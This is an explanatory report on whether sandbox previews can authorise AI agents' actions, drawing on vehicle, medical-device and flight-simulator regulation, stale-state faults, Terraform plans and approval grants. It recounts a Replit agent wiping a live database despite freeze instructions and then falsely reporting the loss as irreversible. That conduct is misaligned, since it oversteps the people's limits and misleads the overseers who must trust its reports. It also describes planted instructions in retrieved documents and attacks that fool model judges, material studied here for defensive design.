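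The Commission has also limited how many people a mistake could affect. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026), driverless vehicles have been allowed on the market since 2022, but with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The Commission is lifting this limit first for automated valet parking, where the car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In exchange, manufacturers face extra tests, such as placing the smallest road user the system can detect just behind a curve or on a ramp. The 2026 changes kept the ban on approval by simulation alone.

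Manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay. Each year they must also show that the vehicles' safety record on the road is consistent with the performance assessed before sale. If the simulation overstated the vehicles' safety, this yearly comparison should reveal it, although somebody may have been hurt by then.

### The UN rules and their status

The UN's vehicle forum voted in June 2026 for new rules on fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. The two texts fall under separate treaties and differ in legal status.

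One is a Global Technical Regulation. Meeting records published in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that twelve parties, including the EU, China and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June, with three countries abstaining. It doesn't take effect automatically. Each country takes the text through its own process and may conclude that it can't adopt the regulation, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

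The other is a UN Regulation on type-approval, provisionally numbered 185, which was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely less on fixed tests than the EU's rules do. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. Manufacturers must validate the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. A June amendment, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires them to document each simulator's scope and limitations.

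Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that manufacturers must show that track and road tests are credible too. This seems sensible, since a test track with dummy pedestrians also imitates a street.

Regulators may come to accept simulation more widely. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the draft UN Regulation that would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, as long as the tests are within the simulator's scope and capability. The EU's 2022 rules, by contrast, require the authority to see the vehicle perform.

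### Medical devices and flight simulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* in November 2023. Under this guidance, a company first states the question the model will help answer and the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role in answering that question. The company then assesses the model's risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be.

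For example, engineers might use a model of metal fatigue to choose which size of heart implant to test in the laboratory. The test may still reveal a weakness if the model picks the wrong size. But if the model replaces the test, the same error could reach a patient, so engineers need much stronger evidence that it is credible. Even then, the model is only part of the application, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the device.

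The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. A language model that predicts what a software tool will do would therefore be outside its scope even if the tool were a medical device.

Flight simulators are the best evidence that simulation should sometimes be enough. Under US rules, a pilot with sufficient experience can take the whole practical test for a new type of jet in a simulator, except for the preflight inspection. The simulator must be at one of the two highest of four levels. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) qualifies each simulator for particular training tasks, based partly on comparisons with data from the real aircraft. The operator must then repeat the objective tests every year and, within the 24 hours before each use, check that the simulator works.

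A simulator can be accurate for some tasks but not others. Older flight simulators could be unreliable in a full stall, where the wings lose much of their lift, because they often lacked good data on how the aircraft behaves there. A pilot who had practised stalls in an inaccurate simulator might have learned the wrong response, so a preview of conditions the simulator models poorly can be worse than no preview. The FAA added standards for stall training in 2016.

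Airlines don't rely entirely on the simulator. Newly qualified pilots make their first flights for the airline under the supervision of a more experienced pilot, who can take over.

### Permission for a type and permission for one action

In all three fields, an outside body accepts a simulator for a stated purpose, demands more evidence where an error would do more harm, and makes the final decision itself. But that decision usually covers a type of vehicle, a device design or a person's qualifications, whereas an agent about to delete a folder needs permission for one action at one moment.

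A pilot may earn a qualification in a simulator, but that qualification does not authorize any particular flight. For each scheduled US airline flight, the captain and a dispatcher must both sign a release, and an air traffic controller must clear the take-off. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles make a similar distinction, since type-approval leaves national governments free to regulate where and how the vehicles operate.

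Regulators use thousands of simulated trips to judge how a system generally behaves. A sandbox run is one forecast about a particular set of files, and it has to be right in that case. Regulators' acceptance of simulation therefore doesn't justify allowing a particular deletion because its sandbox run went well.

Driverless cars, however, do use something closer to a preview that authorises action. Before changing lanes, the car has to assess how dangerous the manoeuvre would be, and if the assessment is favourable, it goes ahead without asking anyone. The approval authority tests this on a track, both with a gap that is safe to enter and with another vehicle approaching from behind. It approves the type of car rather than each lane change, and the car's own forecasts then determine whether individual manoeuvres go ahead.

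A folder's owner uses the same arrangement when they let an agent delete any file that a sandbox run shows to be unused. It works for cars partly because the forecast only has to cover the next few seconds and the car can usually stop safely if something goes wrong. Even after its type is approved, an automated valet parking system must verify its safety conditions at the start of every trip, including that no one is in the car if it isn't allowed to carry passengers.

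### Whether software agents meet these conditions

Some of the conditions are easier to meet for software than for cars. A sandbox can run the real deletion tool on an exact copy of a folder, whereas a driving simulator can only model the tyres and the road. Engineers can also repeat a run thousands of times, save every version and log each difference between the preview and the result. Reporting errors after deployment should also take less effort.

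Stating a purpose is harder for a general agent than for a narrow one. A company could define the purpose of an agent that only removes build outputs from certain folders, and validate a sandbox for that job. But a general agent might edit a spreadsheet and then negotiate with a supplier. "Any task the user requests" isn't an operational design domain, because nobody could choose a representative set of tests for it.

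Software environments also change in ways that roads don't. Braking distances on wet asphalt will be much the same next year, but the operator of an online service can change its interface overnight without telling the people who built a simulation of it. A developer may also replace the agent's language model. The EU rules give approved driving software an identification number so that authorities can tell which software an approval covers. An equivalent for agents would have to cover the model, its instructions, the tools and the sandbox, and a company would have to decide which changes require new validation. If every change did, approvals would probably always lag behind the current version.

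Most agent sandboxes also lack an outside assessor. The team that builds the agent often builds its test environment too, and has an interest in finding it good enough. A company could have a separate security or audit team assess the sandbox, which would be less independent than a public authority but much better than nothing. After modest checks, that team could accept a sandbox run as sufficient grounds for deleting build outputs, while refusing to accept any simulation as sufficient grounds for sending payments.

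A credibility assessment based on typical cases suits cars better than it suits agents that read email or web pages, because attackers, unlike ordinary drivers, look for untested cases.

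## What can change between a preview and the action

An environment can change between the preview and the action. Suppose the agent tests its deletions in a sandbox at 10 a.m., finds that nothing uses the directory of logs, and sends the engineer its list. At noon a colleague saves the only copy of a report in that directory. At 2 p.m. the engineer approves the list. The agent follows it exactly and deletes the report along with the logs, even though the sandbox run was accurate.

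A preview therefore carries less authority as evidence the older it gets, even if it was completely accurate when the software produced it. How fast it loses that authority depends on how often relevant conditions change and on what the software does to detect the changes.

### Checking a name and using it later

Security researchers call the interval between checking a state and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the classic Unix example, a program with special privileges checks that a user may access a file, then opens the file by name. If another program makes that name refer to a different file between the two steps, the privileged program opens a file it never checked. Programmers can avoid this by opening the file once and checking it through that open connection, which keeps referring to the same file even if the name no longer does. Some system calls also check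 and act in a single operation.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal definition for agents that operate web pages. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent checks it, $s_u$ the state when the action arrives, and $\mathrm{Bind}(a,s)$ the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. A fault occurs when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_u).$$

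The state can change between the preview and the action so that the same action refers to something else. A change in state is not a fault by itself. If an advertisement loads at the bottom of a page, for example, "click the Buy button" still refers to the same button.

The definition is less clear about the report among the logs, because "delete this directory" refers to the same directory at ten and at two, although the contents differ. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a written condition that must be true for the action to be safe, and counts a change as harmful if it makes that condition false. This covers the report if somebody thought to require that the directory contain only logs.

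Under either definition, the gap starts when the preview reads the environment, not when somebody approves the result. In the example, the gap is four hours long even if the agent deletes the files a second after the engineer clicks "approve".

### Web pages that change while an agent is thinking

Browser agents face this problem on a shorter timescale at almost every step. The agent captures the page, which keeps changing while a language model chooses an action, typically for 5 to 15 seconds. Jiang and colleagues tested ten popular open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change.

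| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A late advertisement appears where the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises from 500 to 700 dollars when the user's limit is 600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases and the other three failed nine. The real sites included eBay and Amazon, which had rotating promotions; Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, which had live prices; and a Google spreadsheet that several people were editing.

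The researchers scheduled the changes on the constructed pages, so these results show what happens when a page changes at a bad moment, but not how often that happens. Some failures are mild. On the two price sites, an agent failed if it reported a price that was a few seconds old, which a person could easily do too.

The three agents that handled layout changes identify a button by its place in the page's underlying structure. The other seven click at screen coordinates, so they hit whatever is there when the click arrives. One of those seven, Midscene, reads the page's structure but still clicks by position, and it failed too. Identifying elements by structure is also safer when an element disappears, because the action then usually fails instead of landing on something else.

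It doesn't help with the ticket, though, because the Buy button is the same and in the same place, and only the price has changed. It also doesn't help with an expired code, which the agent types into the correct field. In the shared folder, a permanent identifier for the log directory would stop the agent from deleting a different directory that now has the same name, but it wouldn't save the colleague's report.

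*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that making an agent faster solves only part of the problem. An agent attempted two versions of the same changing tasks, with the same observations arriving on the same schedule. It succeeded 96% of the time when its chance to respond stayed open, and 29% when the task moved on while it was thinking. In another task, an agent had to click a moving balloon. At the higher speeds, it always missed, but it always succeeded when the software moved the pending click to the balloon's latest position just before sending it, even though the model took as long to respond as before.

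Updating an action in this way works when the goal stays the same and only a detail has changed. If an agent was told to buy a share while its price is rising, and the price has since started to fall, updating the order would be wrong. Updating is also a problem when a human has to approve the action, since someone who approved a refund of 80 pounds hasn't approved one of 95.

Chen and Wang also distinguish between when the software commits to an action and when the application receives it. Newer observations can correct a pending action only before the software commits. If the balloon moves after that, the remaining options are to deliver the click faster or have the receiving application check it.

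### Tasks that take several tool calls

An agent that uses tools directly, without a screen, can have the same problem between one call and the next. It might find a free hour in a calendar, only for somebody else to book that hour before it does. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first dedicated study of this problem in language-model agents, according to Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Rashidi traces several security problems to the habit of checking an authorization once and then trusting it forever.

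Lilienthal and Hong's benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. The researchers labelled 56 of them as exposed, meaning that one call reads something and a later call relies on it not having changed. A badly timed change could cause a fault in those tasks, but the count doesn't measure how often that would happen.

The study tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were too specific to leave the agent much choice. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 14% of the exposed sequences that the agent produced. It used only the tools' descriptions, with no information about the task. The most effective defence fused two calls into one operation, which removed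 the model's reasoning step between them. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number of affected runs fell only from about eight to five. The 12% figure is also oddly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were exposed. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, it leaves out most of the exposed runs, and the shorter gap is the more reliable result.

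### Checking again just before acting

The simplest remedy is to repeat the check immediately before the action. Jiang and colleagues built this into one of their browser agents. While the model runs, the software records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If it has recorded any changes by the time the agent is about to click, it cancels the click and alerts the user. Otherwise, the click goes ahead.

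Without the check, this agent failed all 14 cases, even when told to be careful about page updates. Adding the check eliminated the failures across ten runs of each case and lengthened each step by less than 0.05 seconds. It left about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, compared with a gap of roughly ten seconds previously. On a page whose price refreshes every five seconds, a refresh would still fall within that gap about once in 40 actions.

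Cancelling a click counts as a success in this test, so the result doesn't show that the agent completed its tasks. If a page refreshes every five seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to think might never be allowed to click. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can trigger unnecessary alerts, but didn't measure how often. The software also checks only the page, so it would miss a login code that expires on the server without changing the page.

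Zheng and colleagues studied which changes should stop an action. In one of their examples, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot (put it into use) because version 17 of its record shows that it passed validation. Somebody then adds an audit note, which makes the record version 18 but doesn't affect whether promotion is safe. A failed validation would also make it version 18, but then the agent should stop.

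The researchers compared three guards on a real database, using sixteen kinds of operation and 3,520 scripted decisions for each guard. None let through an unsafe change under the conditions declared in advance, but they differed greatly in how much harmless work they stopped.

| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
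| the record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| the action's safety conditions no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column includes tasks that another program had already finished by the time the agent acted.

Checking the conditions looks clearly best, but it relies on a complete list of them. When the researchers added five hazards that the list didn't cover, the guard missed all five. It would also miss the quarterly script that reads the logs.

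The source of the version number matters too. When the agent stated which version it had read and the database compared that number with the current one, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions. In 44% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. No unsafe changes got through when the surrounding software recorded the version itself. The models' stated confidence was useless as a warning, because they were almost always confident and couldn't see the change.

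A reasonable compromise is to check more closely when a record has a new version. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to refund a defective order worth 80 pounds, under a limit of 100, and then waits for approval. If the order's record changes during the wait, the software should check whether the change undermines the reasons for the refund. A new delivery note probably doesn't, but a refund that a colleague has already paid does. The limit could also change, and the refund would then be wrong even though the facts about the order still matched the agent's description.

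Certificates go out of date in the same way. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives the example of software that certifies a change to a company's cloud systems. Before anyone uses the certificate, another process may replace the access keys or shut down the machine involved. The proposed broker therefore compares the live systems with the evidence behind the certificate before it acts. It can also revoke certificates.

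### Checking and acting in one step

A second check helps only if nothing changes after it. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that read a record, checked it, and then wrote to it in a separate step. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check.

Databases can close this gap by letting a program include the condition in the write. The program sends an instruction such as "mark this snapshot as promoted if it has passed validation", and the database carries it out as one step. Kubernetes and many web services accept a similar condition on an object's version. For web pages, Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a precondition, or briefly freeze part of the page. Browsers don't currently offer agents either option.

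Lilienthal and Hong's fused tools run the check and the action back to back, which removes the model's thinking time but still leaves a gap of 0.07 seconds. The gap disappears only if the service that holds the data performs both steps as one operation.

That service can usually test only what it stores. A database can check a snapshot's validation status, but it can't check a fact in another company's system unless the two systems coordinate. The condition also has to be a rule that software can evaluate. A file system could apply "delete this directory if nothing has been added since ten o'clock", which would have saved the report, but it couldn't determine whether anyone still needs the directory.

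Fusing the check and the action also leaves no time for anybody to think between them, which is fine for a calendar booking. When a person has to approve the action, it is probably best for them to approve both the action and its conditions, and for the service to test those conditions at the last moment. The folder owner's standing rule about unused files needs the same last-moment test, because as written it would allow the agent to rely on a sandbox run from last month.

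### Locks and expiry times

Software can also prevent changes between the preview and the action by locking the data. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) requires a successful check to "remain protected through use". If a database operation takes a fraction of a millisecond, the lock makes others wait very little. Some databases instead detect conflicts and restart the operation, which gives the same protection without making others wait. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, that approach took a median of 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for a write with a condition attached.

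Locks are much less practical when a person has to approve something. If the agent locked the shared folder at ten and the engineer replied at two, nobody else could save a file there for four hours. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* also points out that an agent may draw its reasons from several databases, documents and outside services, which no single lock covers. A lock on the folder wouldn't stop a colleague from writing a new program that depends on the logs.

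An expiry time is easier to apply, because it doesn't require control over anything else. The approval simply stops being valid after a certain period. If changes that would make the action harmful occur at a steady average rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one during a gap of length $T$ is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Suppose such a change happens once every 1,000 hours on average. The chance of one happening within eight hours is about 0.8%. The earlier example of a file worth a thousand hours of work required a risk below about one in a thousand, so the approval would have to expire after one hour, even if the preview was flawless. With a gap of 0.13 seconds, the risk from change would be about one in 28 million.

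Real changes aren't this regular. People edit shared folders during working hours, and a software release can change many things at once. We may also not know $\lambda$ for a particular folder, although a log of past changes would give a rough estimate. An expiry time also doesn't detect changes. If a colleague saves a report one minute after the preview, an approval that lasts an hour will still cover the deletion.

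Some systems change without anyone interfering. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies software that continually adjusts itself, with a language model approving each adjustment. The system keeps running while the model deliberates, so the approval can be out of date by the time it arrives. The study's timing experiment uses approvals that were correct when given, to separate the effects of delay from those of bad judgement. How long an approval should remain valid depends on how quickly the system changes, and a period that suits a document archive could be far too long for a busy web service.

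### Terraform's saved plans

HashiCorp's Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems, combines several of these remedies. Engineers describe the servers, networks and other objects they want, and Terraform makes the necessary changes. It also keeps a record, called the state, of the objects it manages.

According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first reads the real objects to update its record of them. It then compares them with the engineers' description and lists the changes that would make the objects match the description. An engineer can save the result to a file. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows that this file contains a copy of the description, the recorded state, the input values, the software versions, and each object's settings before and after the change.

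A reviewer can read this file and `terraform apply` can then execute it, so Terraform carries out the same plan the reviewer approved. Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation because it treats passing the file as approval, as HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains. If the engineer runs the command without a file, Terraform makes a new plan and asks for approval of that one.

Software may work out its changes again after a reviewer has approved a plan. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns about this in HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, where some plans are only for discussion and Terraform can't execute them. If the systems change before an engineer starts the real run, Terraform may make changes that nobody had a chance to review.

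Terraform also refuses to execute a saved plan that is out of date. It increases a serial number each time it saves a new version of its record. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that the plan file stores the serial number of the record it was based on and an identifier for that series of records. Terraform won't execute the plan unless both exactly match the latest record. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, HCP Terraform automatically discards outdated plans and may discard plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks.

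In Zheng and colleagues' terms, this guard blocks on any change, because one serial number covers the whole record. If a colleague uses Terraform to alter an unrelated server in the same record, the engineer has to make a new plan and have it reviewed again, which is inconvenient but safe. HashiCorp suggests having only one plan awaiting approval at a time, which avoids much of this repeated work.

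Even a valid Terraform plan can include values that don't exist yet, such as identifiers, which it marks as "known after apply". *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a Terraform design document, requires every value that the plan did specify to stay the same when Terraform works out the final change. An unknown value can become anything of the right type, so a reviewer who approves the plan approves that value without seeing it.

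### Changes that the check on a saved plan can miss

The serial number belongs to Terraform's own record, so it doesn't change when somebody alters a server directly through the cloud provider's website or tools. Terraform also doesn't reread the real objects when it executes a saved plan. In *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021), a practitioner saved a plan to change a server from "micro" to "medium", then used the provider's own tool to change it to "small". Terraform accepted the saved plan and made the server medium.

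In that test, the server ended up at the intended size. But if a colleague had made the server larger than medium that afternoon to handle a rush of customers, the saved plan would presumably have shrunk it again without a warning. If an outside change affects a setting the plan doesn't touch, Terraform leaves the change in place, and nobody learns about it until the next plan.

A new plan would detect many of these changes, but not all. Terraform reads real objects on a "best effort" basis, according to the design document. Some settings are write-only, so Terraform can set them but can't read them back, and a provider may have added features that Terraform's plug-in doesn't support. Terraform also ignores objects it doesn't manage. In the practitioner's example, another administrator adds a new section to a network that Terraform created, and the next plan shows no changes.

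Credentials can also differ between the preview and the action. Some teams make plans with a read-only account and execute them with a more powerful one. HashiCorp warns that Terraform can't detect whether the two accounts give access to the same resources. Teams often supply credentials through environment variables, which are settings a program takes from the computer it runs on, and the plan file doesn't record these.

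Terraform can lock its record so that two runs don't interfere with each other, but the lock doesn't stop someone from making changes through the provider's website. For automated pipelines, HashiCorp advises making sure that nobody can change the systems by any other route, and approving runs promptly. An engineer could also make a second plan just before execution and compare it with the approved one. If the two match, nothing that Terraform can see has changed in a way that affects the plan, and there is much less time for anything else to change before execution.

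A rule against outside changes is hardest to keep in an emergency. HashiCorp's documentation mentions engineers changing systems outside the usual process during an incident, and describes a way to update Terraform's record afterwards. Until someone does that, the record's serial number stays the same, and a plan that a reviewer approved before the incident can still undo the repair.

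## How permission for a specific action is issued

Terraform checks that a saved plan is still current, but it doesn't check whether the person applying the plan was entitled to approve it. Anyone with enough access to run the command can apply the plan. Some newer systems for AI agents try to address this by issuing an explicit permission for each action.

A good preview can't replace permission to act. Suppose a company's treasurer and a new intern each ask an agent to pay a supplier 7,500 dollars. The preview is the same in both cases, because the same amount leaves the same account, but the treasurer may be entitled to make the payment when the intern isn't. Permission must therefore depend on who may decide and under what rules.

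Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, applies the same reasoning to any information an agent comes across. In their example, an agent is allowed to send a summary to a partner company's contact person. A trusted directory can fill in the detail that this person is Alice, but following an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob would widen the permission. Restricting the source to a simple answer doesn't help. If a workflow checks a source for whether a draft is approved for release, a bare "yes" could still send confidential data out of the company, so the software has to check that the source was entitled to give that answer. Likewise, a world model's output of "no violation predicted" doesn't count as approval unless someone has given the model the authority to approve actions.

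Another reason not to treat a preview as a decision is that the agent proposing the action often produces the preview too. The UT Austin lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe an incident from July 2025 on the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day of a project, an agent ran a destructive change on a live database despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, wiping records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that nobody could undo the change, but restoring the data worked. An agent this unreliable about an action it has already taken shouldn't be the final authority on what its next action will do.

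### Approving without a preview

Separating previews from permission could make approval worse if people then approve actions without looking at a preview. Someone who approves "clean up the database" has little idea what they are agreeing to. In the Replit incident, nobody saw the exact change before it ran, and a preview might well have prevented it.

The solution is the blocking use of a preview, in which the preview is required as evidence but does not determine the decision. Similarly, a court can require an expert's report without letting the expert decide the case.

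UT Austin's slides show what a person should see when asked to approve an action. For an agent that publishes a make-up quiz, the request lists the course, the quiz, the student, and the opening and closing times. It also contains a hash of the questions, a short fingerprint that changes if the questions change, and the preconditions that the student hasn't attempted the quiz and that nobody has published it yet.

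After the action, the software writes a receipt that lists the predicted effects beside the observed ones. Over time, these receipts would show a company how often its previews are right, which is the main thing it needs to know when deciding how much weight to give the previews. According to the slides, the agent's own report doesn't count as evidence of what happened.

For emergencies, when waiting for a preview could do harm, the slides suggest a separate route with stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards. They also warn against treating an operator's absence as agreement.

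### Faramesh's three stages

Faramesh, the design by Fatmi mentioned at the start, builds this separation into software. In the first stage the agent only proposes an action, which it can still revise or drop. A separate program then decides, and a tool runs the action only if the decision is favourable. The rule is

$$\text{Exec}(A) \iff \mathcal{B}(A, P, S) = \text{permit},$$

where $A$ is the action, $P$ the policies, $S$ the state of the system and $\mathcal{B}$ the decision function. The function can also return "deny" or "defer", and a deferred action waits for approval, usually from a person. If the function can't reach a decision, for example because a policy is missing, the action doesn't run.

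The function must always give the same answer for the same inputs. *Before the Tool Call* requires something similar and rules out using any model while the software evaluates the request. A language model's forecast can then affect the decision only if the software recorded it beforehand as an input.

An agent can describe one action in many ways, so Faramesh first rewrites each proposal in a standard form. "Deploy the payments service to production" and a tool call containing `"env": "prod"` become the same record, with the same hash. If the decision function permits the action, Faramesh signs a token that contains this hash and identifies the policies and system state behind the decision. The tool rejects any action that doesn't match its token, so an agent with approval to deploy the payments service can't use that approval to deploy something else. This is an example of binding, which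 ties an approval to one exact action and its conditions.

If Faramesh wrongly gives two different actions the same standard form, an approval for one will release the other. Faramesh also uses the hash to detect duplicate requests, so two separate payments of the same amount to the same person could look like one payment sent twice. Adding an invoice number to the record would presumably avoid this.

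Fatmi, who works at The Faramesh Labs, tested the system on a single computer. All 10,000 attempts to call tools directly without a token failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse a token for a different action. When a million copies of one request were sent through 64 parallel workers, the action never ran twice. The median decision took about two milliseconds.

Fatmi reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, a measure that falls whenever an action runs without a valid token. Taken literally, the figure means that seven in every 10,000 attempted actions ran without one, which contradicts the other results. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberately faulty requests, so the figure may include attempts that the tool rejected.

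### One payment, from request to grant

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify in more detail what should happen between a decision and an action. Their example is a payment in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar. A company's treasury has asked for a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC to a recipient called Alice, and the process has six steps:

1. The software fixes the final action, which is to send 7,500 USDC to Alice over a named network for a fee of at most 25 units. It may not leave any relevant detail open.
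2. A separate program compares the payment with the treasury's request and with two policies. The root policy allows at most 10,000 USDC, and requires evidence that Alice is an approved recipient and that the account holds enough money. The operational policy allows at most 9,000 USDC and also requires approval from a minimum number of people.
3. The program checks the evidence, which consists of an entry from the list of approved recipients, a snapshot of the account and a record of the approvals. Each item refers to this exact payment.
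4. The program records its decision to allow the payment, with hashes of everything it relied on. This record doesn't yet let anyone pay.
5. An issuer verifies the record and creates a grant, which allows this payment once.
6. When someone uses the grant, the software checks the conditions again, makes the payment and marks the grant as used, all in one operation.

The decision in step 4 follows a strict rule. If $x$ is the payment and $Q$ the set of evidence requirements, then

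$$\text{allow}(x) \iff R(x) \wedge K(x) \wedge O(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{q \in Q} V(q),$$

where $R(x)$ means that the payment fits the request, $K(x)$ and $O(x)$ that the root and operational policies permit it, and $V(q)$ that valid evidence meets requirement $q$. Missing, expired, unknown or conflicting evidence counts as a failure. Because every condition has to hold, strong evidence on one point can't make up for a failure on another. A payment of 9,500 USDC would satisfy the root policy but fail the operational one, and no operational rule can permit something that the root policy forbids.

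The example doesn't include a preview, but a policy could add one to $Q$, for example by requiring a successful simulation of this exact payment from the last ten minutes. A failed or outdated simulation would then stop the payment. Even with a successful, recent simulation, the payment would still have to meet all the other conditions.

Wu and colleagues describe three things that could go wrong after the grant is issued. If an attacker replaces Alice with Bob, the payment's hash changes and no longer matches the grant. If the approvals expire before anyone uses the grant, the check in step 6 fails. If 32 requests to use the grant arrive at the same moment, only the first succeeds, because the grant has already been used when the others are processed.

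The check in step 6 also requires the current state of the account to match the recorded one exactly. In the example, the recorded state includes a version number for the company's ledger, so even an unrelated payment that changes this number would make the grant unusable. The software would then have to repeat the decision, much as Terraform requires a new plan after any change to its record.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a simpler form of binding. When a call needs approval, the software stores the complete call, including its parameters and the people or objects they refer to. After approval, the software runs the stored call, so the agent can't alter the parameters while it waits, though it can work on other things.

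### What the grant tests leave out

Wu and colleagues built a small version of their system in Python. All 34 fixed test cases and all 15 checks of the grants' behaviour gave the expected results. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant, and exactly one request succeeded. In another 100 trials, they sent a request to use a grant at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no payment followed a revocation.

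These results aren't surprising, because the program keeps its grants in one computer's memory behind a lock that admits one request at a time. The payment was only a test effect inside the same program. A real payment happens on someone else's system, which makes it much harder to pay and mark the grant as used in one operation. If the connection fails, the company may not know whether the payment went through. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a permission at that stage prevents a retry but doesn't show what happened to the original request. The company has to ask the payment service, and until it gets an answer it should treat the money as possibly spent.

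The authors all work at Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which may have a commercial interest in such systems, but they openly acknowledge their design's limits. It can't establish that the evidence is true, that the policies are sensible, or that the structured request captures what the person wanted. If someone chose the wrong recipient at the start, the grant protects that wrong choice from tampering. The grant also can't stop an agent that has another route to the money, such as the account's password.

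Software can also drop restrictions before a request reaches the tool. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a policy correctly allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, but the software then issues a credential that lets the agent send any email. The mail server checks the credential properly, but has no basis for refusing a message to Bob.

### Who may vouch for the facts

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines false evidence in agents that read screenshots, documents and web pages. A model might misread a page and conclude that an invoice comes from an approved supplier. If the software accepts this conclusion as fact, it can release a payment. This can happen without an attacker giving the agent instructions, so filters that look for planted instructions may miss the error.

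In their design, the component that proposes an action "cannot also certify the fact that authorizes it." Developers list the facts that must hold for each type of action. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the user must have intended the content, and any attachment must be allowed. Separate programs examine the page's code, the text visible in the image, and the description that the page provides for screen readers. They issue a record for each fact they can confirm.

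The paper calls these records certificates, although each covers only one fact and doesn't show that the whole action is safe. A gate with fixed rules allows the action only if every fact on the list has a record from a sufficiently trusted source, not counting the agent's own statements. Otherwise it blocks the action or asks for confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues compared the certificate gate with language models acting as judges. A judge based on GPT-5.4 allowed 99% of unsafe actions. Four improved versions, using methods such as step-by-step reasoning or voting among several answers, still allowed 79–91%. The best of them completed only 71% of the harmless tasks. The gate allowed none of the 140 unsafe actions in a test of the full system, and all 60 harmless tasks succeeded.

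The most relevant result for previews is that when the agent supplied its own certificates, the gate allowed all 4,805 unsafe actions in a set of recorded tasks, as many as with no gate. In the forecasting results discussed earlier, some agents became safer when a gate used their own predictions. But those agents mostly had to recognise a risk when asked about it, whereas the agents here had already accepted a false statement as true.

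The percentages make the comparison between the gate and the judges look clearer than it is, because the judges and the full system faced different tasks. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 with different instructions blocked all 40 ordinary unsafe actions but allowed 7 of 30 that the researchers had designed to fool it. The certificate gate blocked all 30. A figure like 99% therefore depends heavily on the tasks and instructions, and newer models may judge better than GPT-5.4 did.

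The gate has weaknesses too. At first, 15% of the researchers' attacks on the checking programs got through. After four fixes, none of 1,700 attacks did, but the researchers designed the fixes with those kinds of attack in mind, so a new kind might succeed. In another test, 428 of 600 attacks that removed or renamed data fields got past a simpler checker. The researchers sum up the remaining risk as

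$$P(\text{false claim releases action}) \le \delta_{\text{list}} + \delta_{\text{software}} + \sum_{q} \varepsilon_q,$$

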